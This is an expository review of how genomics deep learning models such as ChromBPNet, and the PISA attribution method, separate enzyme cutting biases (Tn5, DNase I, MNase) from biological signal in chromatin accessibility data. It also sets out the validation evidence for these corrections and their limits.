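A separate bias model works best when the auditor knows where an unwanted feature comes from and can observe it without the real signal. Experiments that map the genome with DNA-cutting enzymes nearly meet both conditions. Attribution maps showed that networks trained on such data had partly learned which sequences the enzymes prefer to cut, and two research groups rebuilt their networks to exclude these preferences.

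### How an enzyme's preferences enter the data

ATAC-seq and DNase-seq locate open DNA by recording where an enzyme cuts it. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, which also attaches short tags at the cuts, and DNase-seq uses DNase I. A third enzyme, MNase, digests the DNA between nucleosomes and leaves fragments that show where the nucleosomes were. All three enzymes cut some short sequences more readily than others. MNase, for example, favours DNA rich in A and T.

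A network trained to predict the cuts at each base can partly do so by recognising these sequences. This shortcut comes from the measurement itself, so it remains when GC-matched negatives are used, and testing on held-out data from the same experiment doesn't reveal it.

Corrections for this bias existed before these networks did. For instance, *Controls of Nucleosome Positioning in the Human Genome* describes a correction that uses k-mers from the first and last four bases of each MNase fragment and from the bases around each DNase I cut.

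### Enzyme patterns among the motifs

*ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) began with an ordinary convolutional network. From a 2,114-base input, it predicts the total number of cuts in the central 1,000 bases and their *profile*, the probability that a cut falls at each position. In K562 cells, predicted and measured totals correlated at about 0.70, and the predicted profiles also matched the data well.

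The researchers then applied DeepLIFT to each output separately in 30,000 open regions and searched the maps with TF-MoDISco. The maps for the total contained familiar motifs, such as those of CTCF, SP1 and GATA1. These motifs were rarer and distorted in the maps for the profile, where several patterns matched no known protein. The most prominent of these resembled Tn5's cutting preference. A network trained on DNase-seq data had also learned a DNase I pattern, but that pattern had less influence.

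The enzymes' preferences thus mainly affect where the cuts fall within an open region and hardly affect how many there are. An auditor who had computed attributions only for the total number of cuts would have missed these preferences.

### A small model for the enzyme and a large one for the rest

To learn Tn5's preferences separately, Pampari and colleagues needed DNA where the enzyme cuts but few proteins bind. They used closed regions with few cuts, matched to the open regions in GC content. The procedure is as follows:

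1. Train a small network on the closed regions. It considers only about 81 bases around each position, compared with 1,041 for the main network.
2. Run TF-MoDISco on its attributions. If the motif of a DNA-binding protein appears, exclude more of the regions with many cuts and train again.
3. Freeze the small network, so that its weights can't change.
4. Combine it with the large network and train the large one on open and closed regions.
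5. Disconnect the small network and use the large one's predictions alone.

For the profile, the two networks' logits add up at each position, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1:

log p(cut at i) = bias logitᵢ + remaining logitᵢ + constant

Suppose a region has three positions that would receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the cuts if the enzyme had no preference. If the enzyme prefers the third position three to one over each of the others, the observed shares are about 36%, 21% and 43%, so the peak moves from the first position to the third. The frozen network already accounts for this preference, so the large network gains little by learning it. *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* explains that the total is calculated differently, by adding the two networks' predicted numbers of cuts.

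In open regions, the small network's predictions agreed with the attribution maps. Its profiles were quite similar to the measured ones, but its totals had a correlation of −0.16 with the measured totals.

### Checking that the enzyme patterns were gone

The two networks together predicted the K562 data about as well as the original network, so accuracy couldn't show whether the correction had worked. Pampari and colleagues instead searched for the enzyme's patterns in the large network alone. In GM12878, a human blood cell line, Tn5 patterns had dominated the profile maps. They disappeared after the correction, and the remaining motifs were consistent with those from the maps for the total. Around one CTCF site, the corrected map also revealed two weak motifs for ZBTB7A, a protein that reduces openness there according to the model.

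They also inserted motifs into background sequences and averaged the predicted profiles. After correction, Tn5's preferred sequences no longer had an effect. The GATA1 motif was a more convincing control. GM12878 cells don't produce GATA proteins, so the motif shouldn't leave a *footprint*, the dip in cuts where a bound protein shields the DNA. The uncorrected model predicted a footprint identical to the one from the bias model alone, while the corrected model predicted none.

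Finally, they compared networks trained separately on ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data from K562 cells. The two assays use enzymes with different preferences, so removing both biases should make the profiles more alike. They measured the difference between profiles with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that don't overlap.

| Profiles compared | Average distance between the two experiments |
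| --- | --- |
| measured | 0.81 |
| predicted, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| predicted, corrected | 0.26 |

The first drop comes from the networks smoothing out noise, and the second from the correction. But a correction that erased everything would lower the distance even further, to 0, because both profiles would be flat. The footprints show that this didn't happen. Their depths still differed between proteins and were correlated at 0.98 across the two experiments, and DNase I footprints remained narrower than those of Tn5 (25–35 bases against 35–40).

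Other corrections were less complete. TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC, two programs that adjust the data before training, left enzyme patterns in the attribution maps. A bias model trained on naked DNA (purified DNA without its proteins) also left them. Pampari and colleagues conclude that naked DNA doesn't fully capture how the enzyme behaves in a cell.

A bias model can be reused if the experimental method stays the same. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* trained one, confirmed that it had learned Tn5 patterns but no protein motifs, and used it for 1,015 ChromBPNet models covering 203 cell types.

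The correction can also fail. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin* checked for this by inserting Tn5's preferred sequences into random backgrounds and retraining any model that gave some position a probability above 0.002. That threshold is twice the 0.001 each position would get in a flat profile over 1,000 positions. Because the models were selected with this check, a test with the motif of a protein absent from the cells would be better evidence that the correction worked.

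### Motifs and variants after the correction

After removing the enzyme patterns, Pampari and colleagues found between 41 and 60 distinct motifs in each of five cell lines. Some were pairs of motifs with a fixed arrangement. For example, the FOS and TEAD motifs together produced a footprint stronger than the sum of their separate footprints, and changing their spacing or orientation eliminated the extra effect.

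The researchers also used the corrected models to score genetic variants. They predicted the profile for each version of a sequence and measured how the total and the profile's shape changed. One test included about 500 variants associated with differences in open DNA between people, and about 50 times as many controls. The change in shape distinguished the two groups at least as well as the change in the total. A score that combined both with the region's overall openness did best.

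The table compares this combined score with the scores of two other models. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.02. The last column is the correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Model | Training data | Average precision | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gapped k-mer classifier | DNase-seq, 68 million reads | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Enformer, published scores | many datasets, including the same DNase-seq data | 0.33 | 0.56 |
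| Enformer, rescored near the variant | as above | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| ChromBPNet | DNase-seq, 68 million reads | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ChromBPNet | ATAC-seq, 572 million reads | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Enformer is a much larger network that reads about 200,000 bases. Its published scores were low mainly because they summed changes over more than 100,000 bases, which diluted a variant's local effect.

These results show that ChromBPNet is competitive. They don't show that the bias correction helped, because the comparison doesn't include the same network without it. The correction left the attributions for the total unchanged, so any benefit for variants probably comes from the change in shape.

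### One map for every output position

An ordinary attribution map gives each base a single number for its effect on the whole profile. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) instead attribute each output position separately, using a method they call *PISA* (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). It produces a two-dimensional map in which P(i→j) is the contribution of base i to the logit at position j. They calculate these contributions with DeepSHAP, using shuffled copies of the input as references, so the contributions to each output position add up to its logit minus the average logit at that position for the shuffled copies.

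If i runs across the map and j runs down it, a motif with long-range effects appears as a vertical stripe. An enzyme preference appears as a narrow diagonal band, because it affects only cuts close to the preferred sequence. McAnany and colleagues mapped a fruit-fly enhancer with three motifs for Zelda, a protein that opens DNA. The map of the uncorrected ATAC-seq model showed a strong diagonal and three faint stripes, one of them about 800 bases long. The bias model's map contained only the diagonal, and the corrected model's map contained only the stripes.

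The two-dimensional map can also reveal effects that cancel out in an ordinary map. A repeat of C and A near the same enhancer lowered the predicted cuts at its centre and raised them on either side, so it contributed almost nothing to the total. When the researchers replaced 712 such repeats with random bases, the predicted dip flattened but the totals barely changed.

In a published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that PISA is DeepSHAP without the usual final step of combining outputs, not a new attribution method. The researchers agreed that the calculation is trivial and changed their wording, but they see the novelty in the idea and its biological uses.

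#### Why the bias has its own map

The combined model's logit is the sum of the two networks' logits, u + v. BPReveal's *PISA* page, part of the documentation for the group's software, gives the property of Shapley values that makes the separation possible:

φᵢ(u + v) = φᵢ(u) + φᵢ(v)

The combined map is therefore the sum of the bias model's map and the corrected model's map, and an auditor can examine either one alone. With DeepSHAP, the two maps add up to the combined map only approximately.

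Additivity separates what the two networks compute, but it doesn't guarantee that each has learned the right part. If the small network had missed some of Tn5's preferences, the large one could have learned them, and they would appear on the diagonal of its map. The empty diagonal in the corrected fruit-fly map is therefore useful evidence that the large network didn't learn Tn5's preferences.

### Extracting the MNase bias from the two ends of a nucleosome

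MNase needs a different approach because nucleosomes cover most of the yeast genome, leaving no obvious regions with the bias alone. McAnany and colleagues found a solution in the fragments themselves. A network predicted the left and right ends of the fragments as two separate outputs. A base that helps position a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while a base that MNase prefers to cut near should affect only the end beside it. For a base near the left end,

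- contribution to the left end = nucleosome effect + enzyme effect
- contribution to the right end = nucleosome effect

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the enzyme effect. To apply this to whole maps, the researchers shifted one map by 179 bases, the distance at which the two matched best away from the diagonal. They subtracted one map from the other and set everything more than 13 bases from the diagonal to zero. They summed the remaining contributions to each output position to get its bias logit, trained a bias model on these values, and then followed the ChromBPNet procedure.

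Calculating the maps for the whole yeast genome took a few days on three high-end graphics processors. But 1,548 regions, or 15% of the data, produced an equally good bias model, so the method could be practical for larger genomes.

#### How much bias remained

In their *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization* (2026), McAnany and colleagues compare several corrections. They averaged P(i→j) over all pairs of positions the same distance apart and recorded the height of the spike near the cut:

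| Correction | Height of the spike |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.87 |
| bias model trained on naked DNA | 0.23 |
| seqOutBias, a statistical program | 0.07 |
| bias model from nucleosome symmetry | 0.03 |

In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers describe the naked-DNA correction as hardly better than no correction, but by this measure it removed about three quarters of the spike. The measure also favours their own method, which defines bias as whatever lies close to the diagonal and differs between the two ends. The spike would also have shrunk if their method had removed some real local effects along with the bias.

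One reviewer raised the related concern that some of the real signal could end up in the bias track, because nucleosomes aren't perfectly symmetrical and fragments vary in length. In response, the researchers trained bias models only on regions with uniform fragment lengths, which made no noticeable difference. They also varied the 179-base shift. Errors of up to about five bases did little harm, but with larger ones the bias model began to learn the nucleosome pattern around the starts of genes.

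These tests make a large leak unlikely, but they use profiles averaged over many genes, so asymmetries that differ from gene to gene could cancel out. The bias model's motifs provide separate evidence. None of the 40 resembled a known biological motif, and the most common were transitions from AT-rich to GC-rich DNA, which fits MNase's known preference.

#### What the corrected yeast model revealed

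Before the correction, biological motifs were hard to distinguish from the many enzyme patterns. In the corrected model, TF-MoDISco found the motifs of Abf1 and Reb1, two yeast proteins known to position nucleosomes. Their predicted effects extended over about 750 bases, or four to five nucleosomes. TF-MoDISco also found runs of A and a CGCG motif that a nucleosome-moving protein complex recognises. The researchers located 656 Abf1 motifs, 760 Reb1 motifs, 1,543 CGCG motifs and 12,791 runs of A that contributed to the predictions.

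The predicted effects of runs of A on neighbouring nucleosomes need the most caution because MNase favours AT-rich DNA. A real effect is plausible, since the predicted effects reach well beyond the 13 bases attributed to the enzyme and runs of A are known to resist bending. Their strength close to the cut is less certain because the correction has to divide the signal there between the enzyme and the nucleosome.

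McAnany and colleagues next inserted motifs at every position in the genome and recorded whether the predicted nucleosomes changed more on the left or on the right. The direction flipped at 4,498 places, which they call barriers. A reviewer considered the reasoning circular, because a model trained on nucleosome data must learn that Abf1 and Reb1 hold nucleosomes in place. The researchers replied that most barriers aren't near a binding site for either protein and often contain several runs of A instead. This answers the objection only in part, because the same model identified these runs as nucleosome-positioning motifs. Better evidence comes from Micro-C, an experiment that measures contacts between stretches of DNA. More than half the barriers were within 100 bases of a boundary in Micro-C data, which was not used to train the model.

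The researchers also tested the model in living yeast. They used it to design three sets of mutations near the gene PHO5 and measured the nucleosomes in the resulting strains. Two designs worked as predicted, but in the third the model had misplaced a nucleosome. Another reviewer pointed out that the experiment tests the predictive model more than PISA, and the researchers agreed. The experiment also doesn't show how well an uncorrected model would have done.

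### When the subtraction works

The first condition is that the bias can be learned separately from the signal, which can be difficult, as the CA repeats show. When McAnany and colleagues located the repeats by sequence alone, Tn5 cuts peaked there, as expected from the enzyme's preference. But cuts dipped slightly at the repeats that their model identified as important. The same sequence can therefore attract the enzyme in one place and reduce its access in another, and a bias model has to learn only the first effect.

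GC content is even harder to correct for. Pampari and colleagues reject a bias model if it has learned known protein motifs, but they accept other simple patterns, and a diffuse GC effect produces no motif. The bias model could therefore absorb a real effect of GC content. The large network could also use GC content as a shortcut, because the correction targets only what the bias model has learned. Seitz and colleagues found a diffuse background that followed GC content in ChromBPNet. To remove such a cue in the same way, an auditor would need data in which GC content affects the measurement but the biological signal is absent.

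The second condition is that bias and signal combine roughly additively on the logit scale. Let w be 1 if the enzyme's preferred sequence is present and s be 1 if a bound protein shields the DNA. Compare two possible rules for the logit at a position:

- no interaction: 2w − s
- with an interaction: 2w − s − 2ws

A bias model trained on unshielded DNA learns 2w under both rules. Subtracting it from the first rule leaves −s, the protein's effect. Subtracting it from the second leaves −s − 2ws. In shielded DNA, this corrected logit is −1 without the preferred sequence and −3 with it, although the original logit was −1 either way because the enzyme couldn't reach the DNA. The correction has introduced a dependence on the enzyme's sequence that wasn't in the data, and the protein's footprint looks deeper wherever that sequence occurs. With w = s = 0 as the reference, the Shapley values for the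 −3 are −2 for the protein and −1 for the enzyme's sequence.

BPReveal passes the bias model's output through a fitted curve before adding it, which can make the bias stronger or weaker overall. The same curve applies to shielded and unshielded DNA, so it wouldn't correct for a bias that differs between them. An auditor can test for this interaction by inserting the enzyme's preferred sequence into backgrounds with and without a protein's motif. If the corrected model responds to the enzyme's sequence only when the motif is nearby, the two effects were not additive.
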